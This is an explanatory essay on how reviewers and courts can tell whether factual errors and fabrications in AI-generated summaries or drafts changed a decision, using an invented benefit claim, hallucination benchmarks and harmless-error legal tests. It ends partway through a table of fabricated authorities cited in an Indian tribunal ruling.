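# Separating harmful factual errors from harmless ones in AI-assisted decisions

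## What counts as a harmful error in an AI-assisted decision

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person or a piece of software makes using text or advice from an AI system. Such decisions are now common. Asylum caseworkers in Britain have tried AI summaries of interviews, doctors sign clinical notes drafted by AI "scribes", and lawyers file briefs written with AI tools. Some of what these systems produce is false, and people act on it. Anyone who later reviews such a decision has to work out whether the falsehood made a difference, because the decision may still be right despite the mistake. Courts faced the same problem long before AI, when judges or lawyers made mistakes at trial, and they developed the idea of a harmless error, which is a mistake that gives no reason to undo the result.

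An AI-assisted decision usually involves a person. In *Definitions*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, a model produces a prediction, recommendation or classification, and a human considers it with other information and then acts. The ICO also calls it an AI decision when the output takes effect with no human involved. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (automated decision-making), also from the ICO, defines "decision" broadly, as a conclusion that follows some consideration or analysis and that may influence what people do or engage someone's rights. A refused benefit claim is plainly a decision in this sense, while an AI summary of the claimant's file is normally just material for one.

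A *factual error* is a false statement in the AI's output, or an omission that leaves a false picture. A *fabrication* is a factual error in which the AI invents something, such as a source, a quotation or an event. Many writers call this a hallucination, but they use that word loosely. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, applies it to any plausible-looking AI output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information, which includes ordinary mistakes as well as inventions.

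The other two terms describe an error's effect on the decision. A *material error* changed the decision, or could have changed it, under the reviewer's test. A *harmless error* had no effect on the outcome under that test, so the decision may stand. Courts word their tests differently, so the same error can be material under one test and harmless under another.

### A refused claim

Take an invented case. A public agency awards a disability benefit to anyone who scores at least 12 points, and one claimant's true file earns 13. The officer works from an AI summary of that file, which contains four errors:

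- (a) It names the wrong former employer.
- (b) It cites guidance that the AI invented, in support of a rule that does exist.
- (c) It gives the claimant's walking distance as 250 metres. The figure in the medical records is 50. This costs the claimant 4 points.
- (d) It omits a note about the care the claimant needs at night. This costs 2 points.

The officer scores the claim at 7 and refuses it.

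All four are factual errors. Error (b) is a fabrication, and (a) would be one too if the AI invented the employer instead of misreading a line in the file.

### The but-for test

The plainest way to ask whether an error mattered is to ask whether the outcome would have been different but for the error. Let *e* be the AI's text as the officer received it, and *c* the same text with the error corrected. Let D(*e*) be the decision with the error and D(*c*) the decision with it corrected, where the decision-maker, the rest of the evidence and the rules all stay the same. The error changed the outcome if

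D(*e*) ≠ D(*c*)

and left it alone if the two are equal. The comparison is between outcomes, so a correction that lifts a score from 3 to 5 under a 12-point threshold changes nothing: a refusal is still a refusal.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the example of Aisha, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because of an error in its record of her finances. The paper proposes letting her check and correct the record, then running the application again to see whether the decision changes. This but-for test uses the true value, which may or may not change the decision. A lender might instead tell her that she would have qualified with a debt-to-income ratio below some figure, but that only identifies a value that would have changed the decision.

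The decision D(*e*) is on file, but the decision D(*c*) was never made, so someone has to produce or estimate it. Correcting an omission means adding text. An invented citation has at least two possible corrections *c*, because a reviewer could delete it or replace it with a genuine authority, and an officer might respond differently to each.

In the benefit case, correcting all four errors together gives a score of 13 and an award. The summary as a whole therefore changed the outcome, but this result doesn't show which of the four errors mattered.

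### Falsity, effect, harm and fault

Arguments about AI errors often run four questions together:

1. Falsity: was the statement false?
2. Effect: did it change the decision?
3. Harm: did the changed decision hurt anyone?
4. Fault: did someone act wrongly in relying on it?

Whether a statement is false, whether it changed the decision, whether it caused harm, and whether anyone was at fault are separate questions. A false sentence has no effect on a decision if the officer making it never opens the page. If an AI-drafted note wrongly records a penicillin allergy, a doctor may prescribe a different antibiotic that works just as well. The error then changed the decision but did not harm the patient. An error can also cause harm without anyone being at fault, as when an official relies on a summary that competent people had checked and that gave no sign of trouble.

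A person can also be at fault when an error has no effect on the decision. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026. Where a judge adopts it, anyone who files an AI-assisted document must review it carefully and make sure it contains no fictitious cases. A signature certifies that the review took place, and sanctions may follow if it did not. A lawyer who skips the review has broken the rule even if the judge spots the invented case at once and decides the matter on the real law.

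The legal term "harmless" can be confusing because it describes an error's effect, not whether anyone was at fault. Someone may deserve a sanction for letting through an error that was legally harmless, and a material error can leave everybody better off. In AI-assisted work, it may also be unclear who is responsible for the result. The ICO holds that there should be no loss of accountability when AI helps with a decision, but that principle does not establish who is responsible in a given case.

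Evidence that an AI's output is false can be mistaken for evidence that it affected a decision, as a British pilot shows. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Technical specialists read every summary before use and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluators then compared a sample of decisions made with and without the tool. Similar proportions passed quality review, and no one they interviewed felt that a summary had influenced a decision.

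The pilot doesn't support the conclusion that about one summary in eleven is faulty and that the faults do no damage. The faulty summaries the specialists caught never reached a caseworker, so the comparison can't show how they would have affected decisions. The pilot was also small, with 334 logged cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group, and it relied partly on caseworkers' own accounts of what had influenced them.

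### A false statement and a false source

Error (b) needs separate handling because the rule in the summary is real but the guidance cited for it is invented. A reviewer therefore has to check whether any sourced statement is true and whether its source exists and supports it.

Alansari and Luqman (2026) draw a similar line between two kinds of hallucination in *HalluScore*, a set of Arabic test questions. Factual hallucinations contradict verifiable knowledge, while faithfulness hallucinations lack support in the supplied material, even if they happen to be correct. An answer can also match its source and still be false. Shao recounts how Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's article and presented its claim that microscopic bees power computers as fact.

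Correcting the walking distance to 50 metres would have changed the facts the officer was judging, but removing the invented guidance would have left the officer applying the same rule, perhaps with less confidence that it covered the case. Whether that loss of confidence could change a decision is an empirical question. There is also a case for cancelling some decisions over a fabrication, whatever its effect.

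### What an error count leaves out

Most published figures on AI error are rates, and they are about falsity. A good current example comes from Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*. They put questions on law, medicine, research and coding to AI models over several turns of conversation, and told the models to cite a source for each factual claim. Outside coding, a second AI system then extracts the claims, retrieves the cited sources, in full text where it can, and checks them. The hallucination rate is

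H = (hallucinated claims ÷ extracted and verifiable claims) × 100%.

The study counts a claim as hallucinated if its reference fails or does not support the content, so the total includes both invented sources and real ones that are misreported. Even with web search, the best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%. Search mostly prevented invented references. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4%, but content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

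Newer models score much lower on some other measures. *All evaluations*, the results page of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. That figure isn't on the same scale as the earlier ones because its denominator is different. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines this rate as the proportion of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer.

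Applying the *HalluHard* formula to the benefit summary means checking its claims against the case file and the agency's real guidance. If the summary contains 40 checkable claims, errors (a), (b) and (c) each count once, which gives 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. Correcting either the employer's name or the walking distance lowers the rate to 5%, although correcting the distance is worth 4 points to the claimant and correcting the name is worth none. The missing note on night-time care is not a claim, so it is left out of both the error count and the total. Fan and colleagues also limit costs by sampling five claims from each response, so any particular error in a 40-claim summary would have a one-in-eight chance of being checked.

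A benchmark meant for comparing models can reasonably count all errors equally. But its error rate is misleading as a measure of harm, because a wrong employer's name counts as much as a wrong drug dose.

More elaborate scores can have the same weakness. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in each of a set of AI answers to medical questions, then graded the original and altered versions against the checklists that medical benchmarks use. In their opening example, the error multiplies a dose by a hundred, and the two versions get indistinguishable scores. On HealthBench, whose checklists did best, the measure of how reliably the original outscored the altered version was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance.

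Twelve clinical reviewers also assessed a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The clinicians agreed unanimously on wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which were among the errors the checklists caught least well. The researchers had already screened the planted errors for a plausible effect on care, so the 80.3% does not estimate how often ordinary AI errors matter. The reviewers were also predicting D(*c*), and nobody reran the decisions to check their predictions.

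One obvious fix is to weight errors by severity. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored the answers of 21 openly available models on a severity scale from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate of 58.6%, but the number of DeepSeek's errors fell more slowly as severity increased. Wang's general point is convincing, that models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are. The model rankings are fragile, however, since their correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.16 when Wang collapsed the scale to five levels.

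Even a perfect severity score would describe only the text, not the decision. Error (c) removes 4 points from every claimant's score, but someone whose accurate file would earn 20 points could lose 4 and still receive the benefit. Whether an error changes the outcome depends on how close the case was to the threshold and what else was in the file, and an error count doesn't capture either of these.

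Omissions are the largest gap in automated checking. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-drafted clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. The usual automated check is a second language model that compares the note with the consultation transcript. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of this check on pairs of notes that differed by one known error. The checks scored 0.79 to 0.94 at distinguishing the flawed note from the correct one when a fact had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing, where random guessing would score 0.5. Making the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

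Williams argues for a similar view of legal drafting. A reader can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in a document points to an authority it should have mentioned, so the only way to find the omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to save. Likewise, an officer who reads only the summary would see nothing to suggest that the note on night-time care is missing.

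## Choosing a legal test for whether an error mattered

A reviewer who knows that an AI summary was false still needs a test for deciding whether the error mattered. Courts have developed many, in cases about jury trials, veterans' benefits, visas, planning permission and company mergers. The tests differ on three points: whether the error must have influenced the decision or only been capable of influencing it, how probable a different outcome must be, and who bears the burden of proof.

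### Influence, or the capacity to influence

The classic American statement of the actual-influence approach is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a loan-fraud case. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, but their evidence proved at least eight separate ones that had only a broker in common. The jury convicted seven defendants after hearing about schemes in which they had no part. An appeals court upheld the convictions because guilt was "so manifest". The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges can't uphold a conviction merely because enough untainted evidence supports it. They must determine "whether the error itself had substantial influence", and if they remain in "grave doubt" about that, they must overturn the conviction.

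An error can have substantial influence without settling the outcome. England's Court of Appeal took a similar view of official decisions in *E v Home Secretary* (2004), a case about two asylum seekers whose appeal tribunal had refused to look at new evidence on their home countries. The judges held that a court may overturn a decision for a mistake of fact on four conditions:

1. The mistake concerns an existing fact, which includes what evidence was available.
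2. The true position is "uncontentious and objectively verifiable".
3. Neither the claimant nor the claimant's advisers were responsible for the mistake.
4. The mistake played a "material (not necessarily decisive)" part in the tribunal's reasoning.

In the invented benefit claim, the AI summary gave a walking distance of 250 metres, but the medical records give 50. If nothing else in the file contradicts the records, the error clearly meets the first two conditions. It also meets the third, because the claimant did not contribute to it. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what the officer wrote about walking in the reasons for the decision. If the claimant's own adviser had sent in an AI-drafted letter with the wrong figure, the legal challenge would fail on the third condition, however badly the figure distorted the decision.

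Other tests don't require proof that the error actually influenced the decision. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the government wanted to revoke the citizenship a man had gained in 1954, because he had lied about his date and place of birth. The justices borrowed a definition from the law on false statements to officials, under which a misstatement is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" the decision or was capable of influencing it. Under perjury law, too, false testimony "need not have actually influenced, misled or impeded the proceeding", according to *Elements Of Perjury*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual page.

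That test is easy to meet, but some falsehoods still fail it. Justice Scalia, writing for three justices, found that Kungys's birth date and birthplace had no bearing on whether he qualified for citizenship, and that no one had shown the true details would predictably have led officials to a fact that did. The wrong employer's name in the benefit summary looks like the same kind of error, because no points depend on it.

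For texts with many readers, American law has a test based on what a reader would want to know. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a shareholder complained that the document asking investors to approve the sale of their company had omitted facts. The Court held that leaving out a fact is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would think the fact important to their vote. The shareholder doesn't have to show that anyone would have voted differently.

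A lower court had used a looser version of the test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The justices rejected it because companies afraid of being sued would bury their shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". An agency that had to treat every error in an AI summary as material would have a similar reason to pad its summaries with so much detail that nobody would read them.

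### How probable a different outcome must be

*Chapman v. California* (1967), a U.S. Supreme Court case, sets the strictest standard for anyone defending a decision. At a murder trial, the prosecutor had repeatedly told the jury to draw conclusions from the defendants' silence, which the Constitution forbids. The Court refused the defendants' request for automatic reversal for every constitutional error, but held that such an error can be excused only if it was "harmless beyond a reasonable doubt". The justices saw little or no difference between this test and asking whether there was a "reasonable possibility" that the error contributed to the conviction. They accepted that the evidence was reasonably strong but reversed the convictions, because fair-minded jurors might well have acquitted without the prosecutor's comments.

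*Chapman* covers constitutional errors in criminal cases. Greabe (2016), in *The Riddle of Harmless Error Revisited*, notes that some commentators think the Constitution itself requires the *Chapman* rule, while others think judges created it to protect constitutional rights.

A defendant who blames a defence lawyer faces a harder test. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the defendant must show a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. The Court defined this as a probability "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". It rejected requiring proof that the errors more likely than not changed the result, which it considered too strict. It also rejected "some conceivable effect" as too weak, because almost anything a lawyer does would meet that test. The justices expected the difference between their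 test and more-likely-than-not to matter only "in the rarest case". That may be true of trials, where judges seldom put numbers on probabilities, but a reviewer who can rerun a decision many times may often find a 10% to 50% probability that the error changed the result, a range where the two tests can lead to different conclusions.

Australia's High Court set a lower threshold for official decisions in *LPDT v Minister* (2024), a visa case. An error is material if there is a "realistic possibility" that the decision could have been different without the error. The judges stressed the word "could", as opposed to "would". They excluded fanciful possibilities but otherwise treated the threshold as undemanding.

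English courts instead consider how sure they are that nothing would have changed without the error. In judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions in the High Court, section 31(2A) of the *Senior Courts Act 1981* requires the court to refuse a remedy if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant "would not have been substantially different" had the conduct complained of not occurred. Parliament added this rule through the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*. Before then, judges refused a remedy on this ground only when the outcome would inevitably have been the same.

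*Making a difference* (Green and Rowlands, 2026), a barristers' review of the recent cases, explains how the change made the test easier for public bodies to meet. Courts must now refuse a remedy when the test is met, whereas before they could choose whether to refuse. The standard is now "highly likely" rather than "inevitably", and the outcomes with and without the error no longer have to be identical. A judge can still grant a remedy for reasons of "exceptional public interest". Although the test is easier to meet than before, the Court of Appeal has still called the section "a high test to surmount".

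Two planning cases from 2025 show how courts separate harmful errors from harmless ones. In *Bradbury*, a national park authority approved two farm developments before its committee had seen the environmental assessments that the law required. The conditions recommended in the finished assessments were materially identical to those the committee had already imposed, so the court left the permissions in place. In *Greenfields*, a council approved 473 houses without publishing its agreement with the developer. The public never had a chance to comment on how much the developer should pay, and the council lost because the court couldn't tell what difference those comments would have made.

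The section is harder to satisfy when a decision could have had several outcomes. A police federation, the staff association for rank-and-file officers, removed one of its elected chairs over two posts on X without properly considering freedom of expression. According to the case digest in Police Professional's *Westlaw criminal cases update* (2026), the judge found that a proper analysis could realistically have led to no sanction, to guidance or to some training, so the same outcome was not highly likely. This argument is harder to make about AI-assisted decisions that end in a yes or no than about those that set a sentence, a sum of money or a list of conditions.

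If an English government file contains a false AI summary, the claimant must first show that the mistake meets the four conditions in *E*, since a mistake of fact is otherwise not a legal error. The public body can then argue under section 31(2A) that the outcome would very probably have been the same. A claimant can therefore be left without a remedy even if the mistake played a material part in the official's reasoning.

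### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof matters most when nobody can reconstruct what happened, because the party that carries it then loses. This is common in AI-assisted work. An officer may not remember which page of a summary mattered, and the agency may have overwritten the version the officer saw.

American courts normally put the burden of proving that an error was harmful on the person challenging an agency's decision. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009). Woodrow Sanders, a veteran of the Second World War, claimed disability benefits for an eye he said a bazooka explosion had damaged. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) sent him a letter that didn't explain which further evidence it would collect and which he had to supply. A lower court presumed that such mistakes were harmful unless the VA proved otherwise. The Supreme Court rejected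 this presumption, holding that the burden "normally falls upon the party attacking the agency's determination".

The majority gave a practical reason. The VA would have had to prove that no evidence anywhere could have helped Sanders, whereas Sanders only had to say what he would have sent in. He never did so, and he lost. The justices sent the case of a second veteran, Patricia Simmons, back for reconsideration. The VA had accepted that her hearing loss came from her service, her hearing had kept getting worse, and she had missed a medical examination because she never received notice of it.

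Justice Souter, joined by two colleagues, argued in dissent that the VA should have to show that its own failures were harmless, because it has a legal duty to help veterans develop their claims. He said this requirement would give the VA "a strong incentive" to comply with its duty to notify.

The reasons courts give for allocating the burden of proof are more useful than the allocations. In *Chapman* the burden falls on the party that benefited from the error. In *Strickland* it falls on the defendant, because the government isn't responsible for a defence lawyer's mistakes and can't prevent them. In *TSC* the justices resolved doubts in favour of shareholders, partly because management controls what goes into the proxy statement. *Kotteakos* divides the burden by type of error. Whoever complains of a technical error must show harm, but if an error's "natural effect" is to prejudice someone,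 the side defending the verdict must justify it.

Section 31(2A) does not mention a burden of proof, but in practice the public body carries one. In *Hippolyte* (2025), the Home Office refused a St Lucian woman permission to stay in Britain under the Windrush scheme, which is for long-settled Commonwealth citizens and their children, without considering whether to use its discretion to make an exception. The first judge thought it highly likely that the Home Secretary would have refused her anyway, and so refused relief. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision because the Home Secretary had filed no evidence of what she would have done and the judge had substituted his own view. According to Jackson in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, this was the first time an appeal court had reversed a refusal of relief under the section.

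In the UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different* (2026), Matthew Leitch concludes that only the decision-maker can supply the evidence the section calls for. Green and Rowlands add that this evidence should come in a witness statement that fully explains how the decision was made. A department that used an AI summary would need to explain who read it, what else they read, and why they would have decided the same way without the error.

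The majority in *Sanders* accepted that courts may make "empirically based generalizations" about which kinds of error tend to do harm, and that these may influence later cases without controlling them. The justices had in mind generalizations drawn from judicial experience. Experiments showing how often a particular kind of AI error changes decisions could support the same sort of argument, although no figure for errors in general could settle an individual case.

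### A 20% chance under each test

Suppose that the benefit claim had turned on a closer question of judgment, and that the invented guidance was the only error. A reviewer gives the file to 50 other officers. With the guidance in the summary, all 50 refuse the claim. With it removed, 10 of them award the benefit. Ignoring sampling error, the evidence then suggests a 20% chance that the decision would have been different, or

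p = P(D(*c*) ≠ D(*e*)) = 0.2.

The table applies each test to that figure as if the test covered the case. Courts do not set percentages for these tests, so the verdicts are interpretations of their wording.

| Test | What someone must show | Who must show it | Error with a 20% chance of changing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chapman* | Error was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt | Side that benefited | Material |
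| *LPDT* | Realistic possibility of a different outcome | Challenger | Material |
| *Kungys* | Natural tendency to influence the decision | Party alleging the falsehood, by clear and convincing evidence | Material, if the evidence is strong enough |
| *TSC* | Substantial likelihood that a reasonable reader would find it important | Challenger, who gets the benefit of doubts | Probably material |
| *Kotteakos* | Substantial influence, or grave doubt about it | Depends on the kind of error | Unclear, leaning towards material |
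| *E* | Material part in the reasoning, plus three other conditions | Challenger | Unclear |
| *Strickland* | Reasonable probability of a different result | Challenger | Unclear |
| Section 31(2A) | Highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different | Public body, in practice | Unclear |
| *Sanders* | Harm, judged on the whole record | Challenger | Unclear, leaning towards harmless |
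| More likely than not | Probability above 50% | Challenger | Harmless |

*Kungys* comes closest to giving numbers. The Court imagined a lie that hides a fact from officials, and considered the probability that the truth would have prompted an investigation and the probability that the investigation would have uncovered a reason to refuse. It thought it made little difference whether these were 100% and 20%, 51% and 51%, or even 30% and 30%. Multiplying each pair gives a 20%, 26% or 9% chance, roughly, that the truth would have led officials to a reason for refusal. So a 20% chance is enough, and 9% may be too. The standard of proof is demanding, though, because the evidence of the error's tendency to influence the decision has to be "clear, unequivocal, and convincing".

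Section 31(2A) is unclear for a different reason. If p is 0.2, the chance of the same outcome is 0.8, and it is not settled whether 80% is "highly likely". A judge who took the phrase to mean 75% would refuse a remedy, but one who took it to mean 90% would not. The Court of Appeal has described the section as a high test and has been reluctant to guess what an official would have done, both of which favour the claimant.

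Under *E*, and to some extent *Kotteakos*, p alone can't settle whether the error mattered, because p can be 20% in two very different situations. In the first, the officer certainly relied on the invented guidance but had other good reasons to refuse, so removing it would change the outcome only one time in five. The guidance then played a material part. In the second, anyone who read the page containing the guidance would certainly be swayed by it, but there is only a 20% chance that the officer read that page, so the guidance probably played no part.

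Only the more-likely-than-not standard, which is not among the nine named tests, clearly treats the error as harmless. According to *Strickland*, courts widely use that standard when someone asks for a new trial because of newly discovered evidence. People outside the law also tend to think of it first. An agency that adopts it as its rule for AI errors gives the people affected less protection than most of the courts discussed here would.

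### The right result or the actual influence

The tests also reflect a disagreement over whether a reviewer should set the error aside and see if the remaining evidence supports the decision, or determine whether the error influenced the people who made the decision.

The best argument for looking at the result is that a mistake shouldn't give anyone something they were never entitled to. If a claimant's true score is 7 and the threshold is 12, sending the case back produces a second refusal and a longer wait for everyone else. American courts once overturned verdicts for technical slips so readily that, as the Supreme Court recalled in *Kotteakos*, a criminal trial became "a game for sowing reversible error in the record". Looking at the result also lets a reviewer rely on the case file, which can be reread years later, whereas an officer's account of what influenced a decision is hard to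 check.

*Strickland* supports part of this view. Judges applying it ask whether the outcome would have changed, but they assume a reasonable and impartial decision-maker and ignore the habits of the real one. The Court said a defendant has no right to "the luck of a lawless decisionmaker". The experiment with 50 officers fits this approach well because it shows what officers in general would do. It shows much less about the officer who refused the claim.

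The argument for a test of actual influence starts from the fact that the law gave the decision to someone other than the reviewer. In *Kotteakos*, the Court told judges to consider the error's effect "on the minds of other men, not on one's own". It warned that this is easy to forget when the record strongly suggests guilt. The English judges in *Hippolyte* had the same worry about a court making an official's decision itself.

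Relying on the remaining evidence is also a problem because an error can shape the file as well as the decision. An officer who reads a false statement that a claimant can walk 250 metres has no reason to order a mobility assessment. A reviewer who then deletes the false figure finds little evidence of disability and concludes that the refusal was right. In *Greenfields*, the public had not been allowed to comment, so there were no comments to weigh. The justices in *Chapman* made a milder version of this complaint, that California's courts had perhaps overemphasized "overwhelming evidence" of guilt.

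The better test depends on how much freedom the decision-maker had. If fixed rules turn agreed facts into a score, the right result and the result this officer would have reached are the same, provided the officer follows the rules and the file is complete. English law has a similar rule. When a court overturns a tribunal's decision for legal error, section 31 lets it substitute its own decision only if the tribunal could have reached just one decision without the error. Where an official has to weigh competing considerations, a reviewer who asks what the right result was is remaking the decision without authority to do so. It is then better to ask whether the error actually influenced the decision, and *Bradbury* shows that a court can sometimes answer this from documents, without guessing at anyone's thoughts.

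If an AI system made the decision alone and its operator kept the exact version, a reviewer can correct the error and run the system again. This changes the argument somewhat, because no court could do the same with a jury.

### Matching the test to the decision

Courts must use the tests the law sets for them, but an agency, hospital or firm reviewing its own AI-assisted decisions can usually choose a stricter one. The choice should depend on what is at stake, how easy the decision is to undo, and who holds the records.

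For detention, deportation or the removal of a child, the *Chapman* standard is the right one to adopt, because the harm may be impossible to reverse and the public body holds the evidence of what the AI produced and who read it. Even the majority in *Sanders* accepted that it is fair to make a government that wants to take away someone's liberty explain why an error should not upset the result. The standard does require a lot of repeated work. If every reopened case had a 20% chance of ending differently, about four out of five would end the same way. Repeating that much work is reasonable to avoid a wrongful deportation, but it would be hard to justify for a parking permit.

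Refusals of benefits and licences are usually easier to put right, because an officer can look at the claim again within days. A low threshold such as Australia's realistic possibility makes sense for them, since a mistaken refusal can leave someone without income, while a second look takes a few hours. *Sanders* placed the burden of proof on the claimant because the claimant usually knows best how an error did harm. That is true of evidence the claimant would have sent in, but not of an AI summary the claimant has never seen. So the claimant should identify the false statement and any evidence it kept out, and the agency should have to show what its staff did with the summary.

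Some decisions are hard to undo because other people have relied on them. For example, cancelling planning permission after a family has moved in harms people who had nothing to do with the error. Section 31(2A) suits these cases, as long as the public body supports its argument with a proper witness statement, because otherwise the court has only the unsupported claim of the body that made the mistake.

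*TSC* is the right test for a research note or company report that goes to thousands of investors, because nobody can rerun every reader's decision and the publishing firm can check the text before release. The test also covers omissions, which automated checks of AI text often miss.

The *Kungys* test is most useful before anyone makes a decision. A hospital that checks AI-drafted notes before doctors see them can't yet know which errors will change a treatment, but it can look for errors that would naturally tend to, such as a wrong dose. A misspelt street name generally wouldn't count. The test is too broad a reason to cancel decisions already made, because almost any false statement about a relevant fact would meet it. *Kungys* also concerned deliberate lies, which are easier to justify punishing than an AI system's mistakes.

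*Strickland* is the natural model in criminal cases when the error comes from a person's own adviser, such as a defence lawyer who relied on an AI tool. Its reason for putting the burden on the defendant no longer holds if the court or the prosecution supplied the tool, because the state could have prevented the error. The more-likely-than-not test is best kept for low-stakes, easily reversed choices where both sides can see the same records, such as a firm's choice of office supplier.

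Missing records should count against whoever was supposed to keep them. Otherwise, an agency that deletes its AI summaries after a month could defeat most challenges under *Sanders* by waiting, since claimants could not show what the officer had read.

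## Deciding whether a fabrication cancels a decision whatever its effect

The tests above all depend on how an error affected a decision, or might have. For a few kinds of error, courts instead apply an *automatic-reversal rule*, which cancels the decision whether or not the error affected the outcome. American judges overturn a conviction if the trial judge had a financial interest in it, however strong the evidence was. In July 2026 India's Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for rulings that rely on precedents an AI system made up. A few months later, English judges considered an invented case in a prosecutor's file and held that it made no difference.

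### Structural error in American law

Under *Chapman*, the source of the beyond-reasonable-doubt standard, some rights were so basic that a court could never excuse their violation as harmless. The opinion gave three examples: a coerced confession, the denial of a lawyer, and a biased judge. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court removed the coerced confession from that list. Police suspected Oreste Fulminante of murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter. While he was in prison for another crime, a fellow inmate who was a paid FBI informant offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth about the killing, and he confessed.

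A majority of the justices distinguished trial errors from structural defects. A trial error happens while the parties are presenting their case, so an appeal court can weigh it against the other evidence. A structural defect affects the framework of the whole trial, so the court has no untainted evidence to weigh it against. The majority treated a coerced confession as a trial error, because a court can set the confession aside and look at what remains. Fulminante still got a new trial, because a different majority found that admitting his confession had not been harmless.

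Few errors count as structural. They include the complete denial of a lawyer, the exclusion of grand jurors because of their race, and a judge with a stake in the result. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried alcohol offences and collected a fee only when he convicted. The Supreme Court held that the defendant was entitled to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him.

*Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017) sets out why some errors get this treatment. Court officers had kept the public, including the defendant's mother, out of an overcrowded courtroom during two days of jury selection. The Supreme Court gave three reasons for calling an error structural, any of which may be enough:

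- The right protects something other than a correct verdict. Defendants who represent themselves usually do worse, but the choice belongs to them.
- The effects are too hard to measure. Nobody can know how a trial would have gone with the lawyer the defendant wanted.
- The error always makes the trial fundamentally unfair, as when the state gives a poor defendant no lawyer at all.

Weaver still lost, so even a structural error does not always bring automatic reversal. His lawyer had not objected to the closed courtroom, and Weaver raised it years later as a complaint about the lawyer's work. The Court held that he then had to show that the closure had harmed his case, though it assumed that showing the trial had been made fundamentally unfair would also be enough. A late challenge makes a new trial harder to hold, because witnesses forget and evidence disappears.

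These rules apply to criminal trials, and no benefits agency or hospital has to follow them. The reasons behind them still help test whether a decision-maker's AI fabrications should cancel a decision whatever their effect. The difficulty of measuring an error's effect is a weak reason when the fabrication is a legal authority, because a reviewer can look up whether a real case supports the rule. A judge's bias is much harder to check. Nor is a fabrication always unfair, since an invented citation for a rule that everybody accepts may hurt nobody. The more promising reason is that people have an interest in having a human being decide their case by thinking about real law, as well as in getting the right result. The courts that have cancelled decisions over AI fabrications mostly appeal to that interest.

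### A prosecutor's invented case and a tribunal's six authorities

The English case, *R (LYC) v DPP*, concerned a boy accused of raping his sister when he was 11 and she was seven. He challenged the Crown Prosecution Service's (CPS's) decision to continue the prosecution. A senior prosecutor's written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that both sides agreed no such case exists. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. A Guardian article quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) traces the reference to an AI answer in a web search.

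The boy's lawyers replied that the principles in the record did not come from *JTB* either, were wrong in law and were contrary to CPS guidance. The judges found the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but asked whether this mattered to the outcome of the challenge. "Our firm answer is no," they wrote. The question for them was whether any of the principles was wrong, wherever the prosecutor had found it. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others.

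The judges asked whether the prosecutor had the law right, which judges can answer from genuine authorities. They did not ask whether she would have dropped the case had she known that *R v J* was fictitious, so this is not quite a but-for test. Their approach suits a fabrication that supplies only the source for a rule, like the invented guidance in the benefit claim. It would work less well for an invented case about how much weight to give a defendant's age, because a correct principle can still leave the weight to the official.

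The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd.* (2026) began with an unpaid loan. The bank asked a company law tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's debt, and the tribunal agreed in August 2024. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed. She argued that a corporate restructuring had moved the liability to a different company, and that a later loan letter did not mention the guarantee. An appeal tribunal rejected both arguments. Her lawyer then pointed out to the Supreme Court that the legal authorities cited in the first ruling were fake, and the judges checked all six.

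| Authority in the tribunal's ruling | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure* | The reference leads to a real judgment with a different name, and the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India* | Correct reference, but the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* | The citation does not exist |
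| *V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications* | The citation does not exist |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* | Correct reference, but the quoted paragraph does not exist |
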